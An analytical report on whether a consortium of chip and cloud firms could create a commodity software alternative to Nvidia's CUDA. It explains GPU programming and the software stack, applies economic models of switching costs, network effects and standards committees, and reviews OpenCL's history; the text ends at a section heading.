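# Can an Industry Consortium Build a Commodity Alternative to CUDA? The Technical Routes and the Record of Open Standards Against Proprietary Platforms

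## What CUDA is and what an alternative would have to replace

CUDA is Nvidia's proprietary platform for writing software that runs on its graphics processing units (GPUs). It consists of extensions to programming languages such as C++, a compiler, several hundred libraries of ready-made routines, tools for finding errors and slow code, and the driver that connects the software to the chip. Nvidia released it in 2007. Scientists were among its first users, deep-learning researchers adopted it after 2012, and much of the world's AI software now relies on it.

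Other companies also make accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel. AMD sells GPUs, Google designs the TPU, Amazon has Trainium and Huawei has Ascend. Buyers can't easily choose among them on price, because software written for one often runs slowly on another or doesn't run at all. Nvidia's rivals and some of its largest customers have therefore tried many times to build a common software layer, often through a consortium, a formal group of firms that jointly writes a specification or maintains shared software. Whether a consortium can succeed depends a good deal on what it would have to replace, and the programming language is a small part of that.

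### Why an accelerator needs its own programs

An ordinary processor (CPU) has a modest number of fast cores that each work through instructions in sequence. An accelerator has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that work at the same time. This design suits matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices produces about 16.8 million numbers, each the sum of 4,096 products, and so takes roughly 69 billion multiplications. No output depends on any other, so in principle the chip could work on all of them at once.

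Somebody has to divide up the work, though. A CUDA application starts on the CPU, copies its data into the GPU's separate memory, and then starts a kernel, a small program that runs on the accelerator and performs one operation. Here is a kernel that adds two lists of numbers, modelled on the example in Nvidia's *Intro to CUDA C++*, with the line that launches it:

```
__global__ void add(float* x, float* y, float* sum, int n)
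{
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) sum[i] = x[i] + y[i];
}

add<<<4, 256>>>(x, y, sum, 1024);
```

The body of the kernel describes the work of a single thread, and the GPU runs many threads at once with the same code. The last line launches four blocks of 256 threads, one thread for each of the 1,024 additions. Each thread uses its block number and its position in the block to calculate which element to add. Both numbers start at zero, so thread 5 of block 2 computes 2 × 256 + 5 and adds element 517. When there are more threads than elements, the `if` stops the surplus threads from accessing memory past the end of the list.

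Each block runs on one of the chip's streaming multiprocessors, each a group of arithmetic units with its own small memory. Nvidia's *Programming Model* requires that blocks be able to run in any order, so the same program can run on a GPU with one multiprocessor or thousands. The threads in a block run in groups of 32, called warps, and all the threads in a warp execute the same instruction together. If a condition holds for only half of them, the other half are idle until that branch is done. A programmer can ignore warps and still get correct answers, but the program may be slow.

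Memory matters even more. If each thread in the large matrix multiplication computes one output on its own, it reads 8,192 numbers from the GPU's main memory, and all the threads together make about 137 billion reads, ignoring caches. A block of 1,024 threads, the most that current Nvidia GPUs allow, can instead first copy a 32-by-32 square of each matrix into shared memory, a fast store inside the multiprocessor that all threads in the block can use. Because 32 threads then use each copied number, the reads from main memory fall to about 4.3 billion. Nvidia's *Writing SIMT Kernels* likens shared memory to a scratchpad under the programmer's control. It is much smaller than main memory but has higher bandwidth and shorter delays.

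The best size for that square depends on the chip. The amount of shared memory differs between generations of Nvidia GPU, and so can the number of registers, which are even faster and hold each thread's own values. A kernel whose threads need more registers than a multiprocessor has will not launch. More often, a kernel poorly suited to the chip gives the right answer but runs at a fraction of the speed the chip could reach. Performance portability is the degree to which one program runs close to the best achievable speed on several kinds of chip, and it is much harder to achieve than plain portability.

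### From one line of PyTorch to the chip

Most AI developers never write a kernel. They write in a framework, mainly PyTorch, where a matrix multiplication takes one line, `torch.matmul(a, b)`. That call goes first to PyTorch's dispatcher, which selects the version of the operation to run. *How does the dispatcher work?*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, builds a toy dispatcher for matrix multiplication in which each backend (the part of the framework that serves one kind of chip) supplies its own version under the same name. Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) traces a different operation through the same process. There, the choice also depends on the number format and the data's layout in memory, and another layer prepares for the backward pass if the model is being trained.

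On an Nvidia GPU, the version that the dispatcher finds usually calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's linear algebra library, to do the multiplication. PyTorch documents cuBLAS as the default for such operations. For others, such as the convolutions in image models, PyTorch calls a sister library, cuDNN. Mochi Lab's *From Assembly to PyTorch* explains that cuBLAS has many kernels for the same job and selects one according to the size of the matrices. A PyTorch user who profiled a small multiplication found one of these kernels and posted the question *Cuda kernel 'volta_sgemm_128x32_nn' means what?* Volta is a generation of Nvidia chips, and "sgemm" is short for single-precision general matrix multiplication. The user's line of Python named no chip model, but it ran a kernel for that generation.

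CUDA normally compiles such kernels in two stages. The compiler first translates C++ into PTX, an instruction set for an abstract Nvidia processor. A second program then translates PTX into machine code for a specific GPU model. CUDA uses this intermediate step because Nvidia changes the real instructions between generations, so machine code for one major version will not load on the next, as Nvidia's *The CUDA platform* explains. An application can include its PTX, and the driver on the user's machine will compile it for whatever Nvidia GPU is present, even one newer than the application. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* gives the example of a 2018 program, built for the Turing generation, that runs on a 2025 Blackwell GPU. The CUDA runtime then calls the driver to launch the compiled kernel, which performs the multiplication.

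Other languages can also compile to PTX. OpenAI's Triton, a Python-like language for writing kernels, generates PTX when compiling for Nvidia chips. So a developer can give up CUDA C++ and still depend on Nvidia's lower layers.

A rival can enter this stack at several levels. It could accept PTX and translate it for its own chip, offer a library with the same interface as cuBLAS, or register a backend with PyTorch and build everything below that itself. A rival that enters at a higher level has to copy less of CUDA but write and tune far more of its own kernels.

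### How the platform took hold

Before CUDA, researchers who wanted to use a GPU for science had to write their calculations as graphics operations. One of them, Ian Buck, developed a language at Stanford called Brook that hid this step, and then joined Nvidia. In November 2006 the company introduced a chip architecture for both graphics and general computing, and CUDA followed in 2007 as a free download. Nvidia used the architecture in both expensive workstation cards and cheap GeForce gaming cards, so a student could learn CUDA on a home computer.

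*Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (Nickolls, Buck and colleagues, 2008) reported tens of thousands of CUDA developers within a year of the release. Undergraduates at the University of Virginia needed only a three-week module to write a working program for sorting data into clusters, and the University of Illinois ran a semester-long course. The article also reported speed-ups of 10 to 263 times for scientific programs. Those figures overstate the GPU's advantage because they compare it with programs that ran serially on a CPU, and all four authors were at Nvidia when they wrote, one of them on sabbatical from Virginia. The teaching probably mattered more than the speed-ups in the long run.

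Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20* describes CUDA as a multibillion-dollar bet that made no profit for a decade. Nvidia could afford to wait because gamers were buying its chips anyway. A group of firms with separate shareholders may find it hard to be as patient.

The best-known account of what came next is *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 3* (2025) by Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components. Lattner stresses Nvidia's decision to keep its GPUs compatible across generations, even at some loss of efficiency, so that work done on a gaming card carried over to a data centre. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards. When Google released the framework TensorFlow in 2015 and Meta released PyTorch in 2016, Nvidia's engineers tuned cuDNN and other libraries for them, which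 saved both companies the work and tied their frameworks to Nvidia's hardware.

Lattner is also co-founder and chief executive of Modular, which sells a rival software stack, and the series page for *Democratizing AI Compute* advertises that stack. The dates and products in his account are easy to check, and the mechanism he describes is plausible. His prediction that CUDA would only become more entrenched deserves more caution, because his company sells an alternative.

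### The layers a rival would have to match

The language is the easiest layer for a rival to copy, since its model of threads and blocks is not tied to Nvidia's hardware. In 2008, Nickolls, Buck and colleagues described a University of Illinois prototype that compiled CUDA kernels for ordinary multicore CPUs, with good performance. The language also keeps growing. Nvidia's *CUDA Programming Guide* now has chapters on Python and on kernels that programmers write for whole tiles of data instead of single threads.

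Libraries are a larger task. Nvidia advertised more than 900 of them in April 2026, while an undated Nvidia brochure gives "over 400", so the total depends on what the company counts. Few users need more than a fraction of them. A firm that only runs language models could manage with good substitutes for cuBLAS, cuDNN and a few others, whereas a laboratory that simulates molecules needs a different set. The libraries are hard to match because somebody must keep retuning them for every new chip.

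An alternative would also have to replace CUDA's profilers and debuggers. The puzzled PyTorch user learned which kernel had run only because a profiler printed its name. Without such tools, an engineer on a new chip can tell that a program is slow but has to guess why, which can take weeks even when the compiler is excellent.

Large models don't fit on one chip, so training spreads them over thousands of accelerators that have to exchange results constantly. Nvidia also supplies a library for this exchange, NCCL, which it tunes for its own links between chips. A rival accelerator may match an Nvidia GPU on a single multiplication and still be much slower in a cluster, because its arithmetic units have to wait for data from other chips.

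The last layer is the developers who know CUDA. Nvidia put their number at 6 million in 2026, but its April announcement gives the same figure for everyone who has used CUDA since 2006, which suggests that fewer use it today. Even so, an employer can hire someone who knows CUDA far more easily than someone who knows any rival platform, and the need to retrain staff is one reason users stay with CUDA.

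These layers support one another. A chip with a good compiler but no profiler is frustrating to use, and few people will learn to use it. A demonstration that one CUDA program runs on another company's chip is therefore little evidence that an alternative could replace CUDA.

### Nvidia's position in late 2026

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about double the figure of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, or 93% of the total. The gross margin was 74.8%, so making the products cost about a quarter of what customers paid. Citing the company's filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) attributes $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue to hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet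 companies. A small number of buyers therefore supply more than half of the business that CUDA protects.

Nvidia's share of all accelerators depends on how it is measured. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand*, an automated market summary, cites a figure from the research firm IDC of about 81% of the market for AI data-centre chips in 2026. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI adds up computing power delivered over several years, whereas market figures usually cover one year's sales. Measuring sales in dollars also gives extra weight to Nvidia because its margins are high, while Google gets its TPUs from supply partners such as Broadcom at a price closer to cost.

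The capacity figure is the more useful of the two for a question about software, though it has weaknesses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, by comparing specified peak speeds. Most of the estimates have a 90% confidence interval that spans a factor of about two, with Nvidia's the most certain and Amazon's the least. Peak speed also leaves out the effect of software, so a chip whose libraries reach only half of its potential counts in full. If rival software is on average worse than CUDA, Nvidia's share of the useful work is higher than its share of the capacity.

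### A test for a commodity alternative

A commodity alternative to CUDA would be a software layer that lets buyers choose chips on price, speed and supply. It must let the same program run on chips from different sellers, at close to full speed on each, and no single chip seller can control the interface, meaning the commands and behaviours that programs rely on.

The condition about speed determines whether the choice is worth anything. Suppose a rival chip equals Nvidia's on paper and costs 30% less. If its software reaches only 60% of the speed that Nvidia's does, each unit of work costs 0.7 ÷ 0.6 times as much, or about 17% more. Requiring perfection would be too strict, however, because CUDA itself falls short of it. Lattner points out that FlashAttention-3, a widely used kernel for language models, was written only for Nvidia's Hopper generation. If experts rewrite their most important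 kernels for each new Nvidia chip, an open alternative can hardly be expected to spare them all such work. It would be enough if ordinary programs ran at close to full speed without changes and only a few widely shared kernels had to be rewritten.

The condition about control is easier to overlook. A perfect copy of CUDA on AMD's chips would meet the conditions about running and speed, but Nvidia would still decide what the next version contained. It could add features that suited its next chip, and its rivals would learn of them when customers did. It could also use licence terms against them. The condition applies to chip sellers because they have hardware to favour. A software company in charge of the interface would bring its own risks, but it would have less reason to make one brand of chip look slow.

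A commodity alternative to CUDA would be a stronger result than one large buyer being able to leave Nvidia, which has already happened to a considerable extent. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own TPUs. Google designs the chip, employs the compiler engineers and writes many of the programs, so it can do without CUDA for much of its work and needs no consortium. The AI company Anthropic has become an outside customer for TPUs, which gives a second large user an alternative to Nvidia, but TPUs also come from a single seller.

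Exits of this kind could do Nvidia real harm. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and each of them can pay engineers to move its most important programs off CUDA. A university laboratory with a few dozen GPUs and years of CUDA code cannot afford to do the same, so it gains from Google's independence only if competition lowers Nvidia's prices. There is little sign of that so far. Nvidia's gross margin rose by 1.4 percentage points over the year to October 2026, though the company expects it to fall to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter.

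## Why users stay and why consortium members underinvest

A customer who could buy cheaper chips from one of Nvidia's rivals may still be right to stay with Nvidia. Economists have modelled such decisions since the 1980s, with telephones, typewriters and mainframe computers in mind, and much of what they found applies to accelerators. Their models also help explain why the firms that would gain most from an alternative to CUDA have good reasons to spend too little on it.

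### The cost of leaving

A switching cost is whatever a user must spend or give up to move from one platform to another. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, trace such costs to investments that a customer made for one seller and would have to repeat for the next. A CUDA user's investments are mostly in code and skills. To switch, engineers have to rewrite kernels, replace libraries, learn new tools and check that the program still gives the same answers. Most of that work costs about the same whether the program will run on fifty chips or fifty thousand, so whether switching is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the buyer.

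Here is an example with invented numbers. Nvidia's chip costs $40,000. A rival's costs $28,000 and runs the buyer's programs at 80% of the speed, and porting those programs costs $20 million. The buyer needs 1.25 rival chips, costing $35,000, to replace each Nvidia chip, and so saves $5,000 per Nvidia chip replaced. A company with enough work for 10,000 Nvidia chips would buy 12,500 of the rival's and save $50 million, or $30 million after paying for the port. A company with enough work for 500 would save only $2.5 million on chips and lose $17.5 million overall. The buyer breaks even at $20 million ÷ $5,000, or 4,000 Nvidia chips.

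That point moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Saving per Nvidia chip replaced | Break-even (Nvidia chips) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | 4,000 |
| The rival reaches 90% of the speed | $8,889 | 2,250 |
| The rival reaches only 70% | $0 | None |
| Porting costs $2 million | $5,000 | 400 |
| Nvidia cuts its price to $37,000 | $2,000 | 10,000 |
| Every chip also needs $15,000 of servers and power | $1,250 | 16,000 |

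A slower chip needs more of everything around it, including servers and power, to do the same work, so the discount on the chip alone overstates the saving. Porting is also rarely a one-time cost, because programs and chips change. But AI systems that write kernels are making ports cheaper, and a tenfold fall in the cost would make porting worthwhile for buyers a tenth of the size.

So a large enough buyer can leave Nvidia without a common standard, but small buyers need somebody else to pay for the port or a way to share its cost. Forty companies with work for 500 chips each would save $2.5 million apiece, or $100 million together. If one port served them all, each would pay $500,000 for it. Sharing a port is realistic for PyTorch and the most common libraries, but much less so for a laboratory's own code.

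The rival chip seller is the obvious candidate to pay for a port, since it can recover the money through sales. AMD has gone further and offered some very large customers its own shares as a reward for buying its chips. But a seller pays only for ports to its own chips, so a customer who moves to AMD at AMD's expense gains a second supplier but still needs another port to use a third.

There is more theory about switching costs than evidence of their size. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study that controlled for other reasons to prefer a vendor and still found that US federal agencies in the 1970s tended to buy mainframes from the one they already used. They also write that sellers in markets with switching costs often offer bargains to new customers and charge more once those customers are committed. Nvidia's free software and high margins fit this pattern, though a chip shortage would also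 produce high margins.

### Why an early lead lasts

Even if porting code were free, the new platform would have fewer users than CUDA, and a platform's value to each user often grows with the number of other users. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish several sources of this network effect. A telephone is more useful when more people have one. A popular computer attracts more software, which in turn attracts more buyers. A common car is easier to repair because more mechanics know it. CUDA benefits mainly in the last two ways, through its libraries and the engineers who can fix a slow kernel.

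In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay *r* + *v*(*y*) for a product, where *r* is what the product is worth to that buyer if nobody else uses it and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of a network with *y* users. Buyers have to choose before they know how large each network will be, so they act on their expectations. If they all expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product and that seller will dominate, even when a competitor's product is just as good. Katz and Shapiro thought that IBM's reputation as a market leader might explain its rapid rise in personal computers.

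A better product can therefore lose for a while, and whether it keeps losing depends on who has to switch first. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) describes a market in which users can only switch gradually and the early ones bear most of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. Farrell and Saloner compared such users to penguins that want to dive for fish but know that the first one in is most exposed to predators.

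Users can be surprisingly reluctant to move first. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model by Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz in which nobody can time a move exactly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two laboratories share code and both use CUDA. Each gets a benefit of 8 a month while both stay and would get 10 if both used an open alternative. A laboratory left alone on CUDA gets 6, and one alone on the alternative gets nothing. If both plan to switch at the same time, each has an even chance of accidentally moving first. During a short delay, a laboratory gets 8 a month instead of nothing if it would otherwise have moved first, and 6 instead of 10 if it would have moved second. The possible gain of 8 outweighs the equally likely loss of 4, so neither moves, although both would prefer to be on the alternative together.

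A user who moves first can break the deadlock. In an earlier model, from 1985, Farrell and Saloner had users choose one after another, fully knowing each other's preferences, so the first could adopt the better technology confident that the rest would follow. Farrell and Klemperer doubt that anyone would rely on a long chain of such reasoning, but they think it works better when the first user is large, because its move changes everyone else's incentives. In the AI market, the five companies that own most of the computing capacity are that large.

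Rapid growth also helps challengers, because new users soon outnumber old ones. AI's growth makes it look more open than most markets, but this overstates the challengers' chances, because the installed base that matters for CUDA consists more of programs and trained people than of chips. A company that buys its first accelerator this year will probably run PyTorch code that somebody else tuned for Nvidia.

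Challengers can also hinder one another, a problem Farrell and Klemperer call splintering. One of their examples is quadraphonic sound, the four-channel forerunner of surround sound, which failed in the 1970s partly because its makers sold incompatible systems. Early car manufacturers, by contrast, held meetings to standardise their parts. Any of them could have copied another's specifications without a meeting, but apparently none found it worthwhile to do so alone. A consortium can help in the same way, by leading everyone to expect the same alternative.

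Some economists think this account exaggerates lock-in. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued that success in software has followed product quality. Farrell and Klemperer are more concerned about lock-in, but the objection has some merit in Nvidia's case. Its libraries are good, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether a buyer stays for that reason or because leaving is expensive.

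### Who wants a common standard

If rival chips could all run the same software, buyers of any one of them would benefit from the whole network, but the sellers would not share equally in that gain. An example using Katz and Shapiro's equations and invented values can show why. Two firms sell equally good chips that cost nothing to make. The keenest buyer would pay 10 for a chip with no other users, and other buyers would pay less. Each would pay an extra 4√*y* if the network had *y* users.

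If the chips are incompatible and everybody expects the first firm to dominate, the first firm makes a profit of about 142 and the second sells nothing. If the chips are compatible, each firm makes about 81. Compatibility raises total profit from 142 to 162, increases total sales by half and lowers the price by a quarter, but the first firm loses 61, so it will refuse. Two firms that started as equals would both agree to compatibility, since incompatible chips would earn them only 46 each.

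The second firm could pay the leader 61 for its consent and still be about 20 better off. Katz and Shapiro show that such payments make agreement more likely, but Farrell and Klemperer note that voluntary standards bodies generally don't arrange them. It is also hard to imagine AMD paying Nvidia for the right to take its customers.

Nvidia's rivals can still agree on a standard among themselves. But in Katz and Shapiro's model, a group of firms can make their products compatible and all fail anyway if buyers keep expecting an outsider to win. A shared specification therefore has to change those expectations, which probably requires visible commitments from buyers, and a list of member companies is a weak substitute.

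A firm can also make its products compatible by building an adapter, which it can do without anyone's consent. In the 1960s Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's. A tool that translates CUDA programs for AMD's chips takes the same approach. Katz and Shapiro point out that patents and copyright largely determine whether a firm can build an adapter or needs permission. The firm that builds one pays the whole cost, while everyone else whose products become compatible benefits for free.

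Besen and Farrell (1994), in *Choosing How to Compete*, describe firms as choosing between fighting to establish a standard and competing within a shared one. When firms disagree about which they want, much depends on whether the firm that doesn't want to share a standard can keep others out. According to Farrell and Klemperer, it can do so with intellectual property, secrecy or frequent changes to its interface. Nvidia can use all three, at least for the parts of CUDA below the programming language.

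*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four ways an industry can reach a common interface. Users may converge without a central decision, firms may negotiate in a committee, everyone may follow a leader, or somebody may supply converters or support several platforms at once. CUDA's challengers have tried most of these together. For example, the UXL Foundation, a consortium of chip and software companies, is a committee, and PyTorch's many backends support several platforms. The committee is the only path that requires its members to agree before anyone can start.

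### Who pays for shared software

Even if the firms agree, they still have to pay for compilers, libraries, tests and documentation that every member can use, and each would rather the others paid. A simple model with invented numbers gives an idea of how much damage this does.

Suppose that when the members spend a total of *x* on the shared software, it is worth 2√(*Ax*) to all of them together, where *A* measures how valuable the project could be. Each further dollar adds less value than the one before. The next dollar adds √(*A*/*x*) dollars of value, which falls to one dollar at *x* = *A*, the best total for the group. But if there are four equal members, each receives only a quarter of the added value and will stop paying when ¼√(*A*/*x*) = 1. Total spending then stops at *x* = *A*/16, a sixteenth of the best amount.

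With *A* at $160 million, the four members spend $10 million in total. The software is then worth $80 million to them, for a net gain of $70 million. If they spent $160 million, it would be worth $320 million and the net gain would be $160 million. An agreement to pay $40 million each would raise each member's net gain from $17.5 million to $40 million. But a member who broke the agreement while the other three paid would get about $69 million of value without paying, so the agreement needs compulsory fees or some other penalty.

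The result changes a good deal with the membership. In the table, "stake" means a member's own benefit from any given amount of software.

| Members | What they spend separately | Best total for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Four with equal stakes | $10 million | $160 million |
| Eight, each with the same stake as those four | $10 million | $640 million |
| Four, one of which receives 70% of the value | $78 million | $160 million |
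| The original four and a buyer with twice the stake of each | $40 million | $360 million |

Adding four more members of the same size makes the software more valuable but raises no more money, because each member's incentive to spend is unchanged. A long membership list is therefore poor evidence that a project has enough engineers. Adding one buyer with a large stake quadruples the budget, but it is still far below the best amount. In the model, that buyer pays all of it, since the others can now stop contributing.

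One member with most of the gain does better still, spending nearly eight times as much as four equal members. A consortium therefore raises the most money when it most resembles a single firm. Nvidia is the extreme case. It collects the profit from every GPU that CUDA helps to sell, so it has reason to pay for work that four equal partners would leave to one another.

Several of the model's assumptions push its result towards too little spending. Members decide separately how much to spend, and one member's dollar is as useful as another's. They also can't stop non-payers from using the software, which is true of most open-source projects. In practice, firms also get private benefits from contributing, such as influence over the design and engineers who know the code. An AMD engineer who tunes a shared library for AMD's chips does work that AMD would pay for anyway. The shortage should therefore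 be worst in work that favours no particular firm. I expect a consortium to have plenty of backends but too few conformance tests, profilers and people to review other firms' code.

Underinvestment is worse than in the model because a chip seller, unlike the model's members, may lose if the software succeeds. If shared software lets customers leave Nvidia for AMD, it also lets them leave AMD for another vendor.

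### Cheap complements

Two products are complements when people who buy one also want the other, as with cars and petrol. Cheaper petrol makes a car more attractive, so a car maker gains when many firms compete to sell petrol. In a 2002 essay, the software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky described a general strategy in which computer companies try to turn the complements of their own products into commodities. Farrell and Klemperer give the example of Intel, which championed, and sometimes imposed, compatibility in the layers around its processors.

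Nvidia follows the same strategy with CUDA. It sells chips and gives the software away, so a consortium can't win users by charging less for software.

Software is a complement for AMD, too. AMD sells chips, so it has a strong incentive to make the software free and good, but it also wants its chips to remain hard to replace. Farrell and Klemperer observe that each firm in such a contest would like a one-way converter, which lets its customers use the rival's network but gives the rival nothing in return. A tool that moves CUDA programs to AMD's chips is therefore more attractive to AMD than a common layer that also moves them on to Intel's.

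A cloud company's position is different because it buys chips and sells computing. If it bought 100,000 accelerators a year (another invented figure) and competition lowered the price of each by $5,000, it would save $500 million a year. One year's savings would pay for the whole $160 million software project about three times, whichever chip seller won. Cloud companies therefore look like the members a consortium needs, ones with a large stake in the result.

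Cloud companies have a limited interest in a shared alternative to CUDA. If competing clouds also got the cheaper chips, competition would force them all to pass much of the saving on to customers, so a cloud company may prefer a port that it keeps to itself. Google and Amazon may also be keener to make Nvidia's chips replaceable than to make their own replaceable. Farrell and Klemperer suggest that users generally find it easier than sellers to agree on a standard, because they compete less with one another, but that there are usually too many users to organise. The largest AI buyers are few enough to organise, but they compete fiercely, which may make agreement harder.

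### How commercial stakes slow a committee

Consortium members must agree on a design for the shared software as well as fund it. *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013) treats agreeing on a design and providing the platform as separate problems for a standards body. The best measurements of how long agreement takes come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the voluntary body that writes many of the internet's technical standards.

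*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) covers 3,521 proposals that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. Over roughly that period, the internet became commercial, and the share of IETF participants from private companies rose from about 50% to over 80%. Simcoe measured commercial interest in each working group by the share of email domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

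The technology was also becoming more complicated, which could itself have increased delays, so Simcoe used a comparison group. The IETF publishes some documents as standards and others only as information or experiments, and both kinds go through the same process. Only standards carry the IETF's endorsement, so companies have much less reason to fight over the other documents. If commercial participation slows standards more than it slows the others, a struggle over who gains is a likely cause.

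Standards took 774 days on average, and the other published documents took 595. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time for a standard. For the 30-point rise of the 1990s, that comes to 234 days, about eight months. The effect was larger for standards close to the applications, where the technology was changing faster. Comparing the two kinds of document removes delays common to both, but it can't rule out another cause that slowed only standards and grew along with commercial interest.

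Applying the figure to accelerators takes some care. IETF groups wrote specifications, and nearly everyone in a chip consortium already works for a company, so there is no similar rise in corporate participation to multiply by 7.8. Still, two years is a long time to agree on an interface when Nvidia plans a new generation of data-centre chips about every year and can decide on its software without a vote.

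Some of the delay may be worthwhile. In Simcoe's model, proposals improve while members argue, and the committee waits too long only if members both gain privately from winning and find concessions difficult. Technical compromises and generous patent licences can make concessions easier. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models the process as a war of attrition, in which supporters of a better proposal tend to hold out longer. This favours better proposals but takes time, and an immediate random choice can sometimes give a better overall result.

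Voting rules can also delay a standard. Farrell and Klemperer report that delays can become very long when near-unanimous support is required, because a member who gives way gains nothing until the others do the same. Farrell and Simcoe find that a neutral party with the power to break deadlocks can improve on both waiting and random choice, even if it knows nothing about the quality of the proposals. In a chip consortium, an engineer employed by one of the sellers would struggle to fill that role, and a software foundation with its own staff would be better placed.

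## Open standards for accelerators: OpenCL, SYCL and the UXL Foundation

The most direct way for a consortium to replace CUDA is to write a specification for every chip company to implement. Members agree on the text, each vendor builds a compiler and driver for it, the products go through conformance tests, and developers rewrite their programs in the new language. Chip companies have tried this several times since 2008. The best-known attempt, OpenCL, had an agreed specification within six months but ran into trouble at every later step.

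### A quick agreement

Apple drafted OpenCL (Open Computing Language) with AMD, Intel, Nvidia and others so that developers could program CPUs, GPUs and other processors in one C-like language. In 2008 Apple took the draft to the Khronos Group, the consortium that also maintains the graphics standards OpenGL and Vulkan. Khronos ratified version 1.0 six months later. Dr. Dobb's listed IBM, Motorola and the game publisher Electronic Arts among the companies involved.

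This was about four times as fast as the average internet standard in Simcoe's study. Khronos Group's slide deck *OpenCL Overview GDC Mar09* (2009) credits the speed to a strong initial proposal and "a shared commercial incentive to work quickly". Apple also served as specification editor. CUDA was barely a year old, so few members had much invested in a competing interface. A committee can evidently move fast when one member brings a nearly finished design and the others have little to lose by accepting it.

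The kernel language was close to CUDA's. Here is the addition kernel from the start of the report in OpenCL:

```
__kernel void add(__global const float* x,
                  __global const float* y,
                  __global float* sum)
{
    int i = get_global_id(0);
    sum[i] = x[i] + y[i];
}
```

The call to `get_global_id` replaces CUDA's arithmetic with block and thread numbers, but the bigger difference is in the code around the kernel. In CUDA, a programmer can keep the kernel and the CPU code in one file and launch the kernel with one line. An OpenCL application normally passes the kernel as text to the chip vendor's driver, which compiles it while the application is running. Before the launch, the application must also find a device, set up a command queue and pass each argument in a separate call. This approach lets an application run on a chip that its author has never seen,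 but it takes much more code, and the compiler finds mistakes in the kernel only at run time.

### Many implementations and a shrinking core

Khronos published OpenCL as a specification, and each vendor had to implement it. In Modular's *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 5*, Chris Lattner, a lead engineer on Apple's implementation, writes that Apple contributed the specification without a full reference implementation. Part of Apple's compiler was open source, but there was no shared runtime, so each vendor had to finish the compiler and write the rest itself. If one vendor fixed a bug or found a faster way to launch kernels, the others didn't benefit.

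Vendors also added their own features through extensions, which other vendors could ignore. Lattner attributes the growth of these extensions to the fact that the companies developing the standard together were also competitors. A company that told the committee about its next chip would give its rivals a head start, so it waited until the chip was on sale and then offered the new feature as an extension. The common core therefore always lagged behind the hardware, and developers had to give up portability to get the speed that the extensions offered.

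OpenCL's most damaging gap for AI was in matrix multiplication. Nvidia's GPUs have had special units for it, called Tensor Cores, since 2017. Lattner writes that OpenCL has no standard way to use such units, so programs often run five to ten times slower in OpenCL than in CUDA. He gives no benchmark for the figure, and it can't be true of programs that do little matrix arithmetic. But for large language models, even half that slowdown would outweigh any plausible discount on a chip.

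Khronos couldn't make its members adopt new versions either. OpenCL 2.0, released in 2013, required shared virtual memory, which lets the CPU and the accelerator use the same memory addresses. DevClass mentions that Nvidia had problems with this feature, and Nvidia's drivers never fully supported 2.0. An application that had to run on every vendor's chips was limited to version 1.2, released in 2011.

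In April 2020 Khronos based the required core of OpenCL 3.0 on version 1.2 and made everything from the 2.x versions optional. AnandTech's *Khronos Announces OpenCL 3.0* called this a large step backwards with no obvious parallel in the computing industry. Neil Trevett, who chaired the OpenCL working group, defended the change in the announcement carried by TechPowerUp (2020), saying that version 1.2 had proved to be the baseline that all vendors and markets needed. Thacker (2020), writing for computer artists, said it made OpenCL "a partial standard". Both descriptions are fair, because the required core now matched what developers could rely on but lacked nearly a decade of new features.

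Some of them have since returned. According to Khronos Group's *OpenCL 3.1 is here*, the newer version requires every implementation to accept kernels in SPIR-V, Khronos's intermediate representation, which is comparable to Nvidia's PTX. It also adds to the core both subgroups, the equivalent of CUDA's warps, and instructions that multiply and add short lists of integers. Those instructions help AI models that use small integers, but the announcement does not list support for matrix units among the changes. Ježek's *První implementaci OpenCL 3.1 má Mesa Rusticl pro Apple M1/M2* reports that the first implementation appeared two months after the final specification. It came from Mesa, an open-source driver project, and runs on Apple's chips under Linux, although Apple had long since given up on OpenCL.

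### Tests that leave out speed

A company must pass Khronos's conformance tests before it can use the OpenCL name for a product. Lattner considers the tests weak. Stronger tests would have caught more bugs, but they would not have closed the gap with CUDA, because conformance tests check correctness, not speed. A driver that runs every kernel at a tenth of the chip's potential speed can pass. Adding a speed requirement would have been awkward because members would have had to agree on a threshold that some of their own products might fail.

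### Lattner's case against committees

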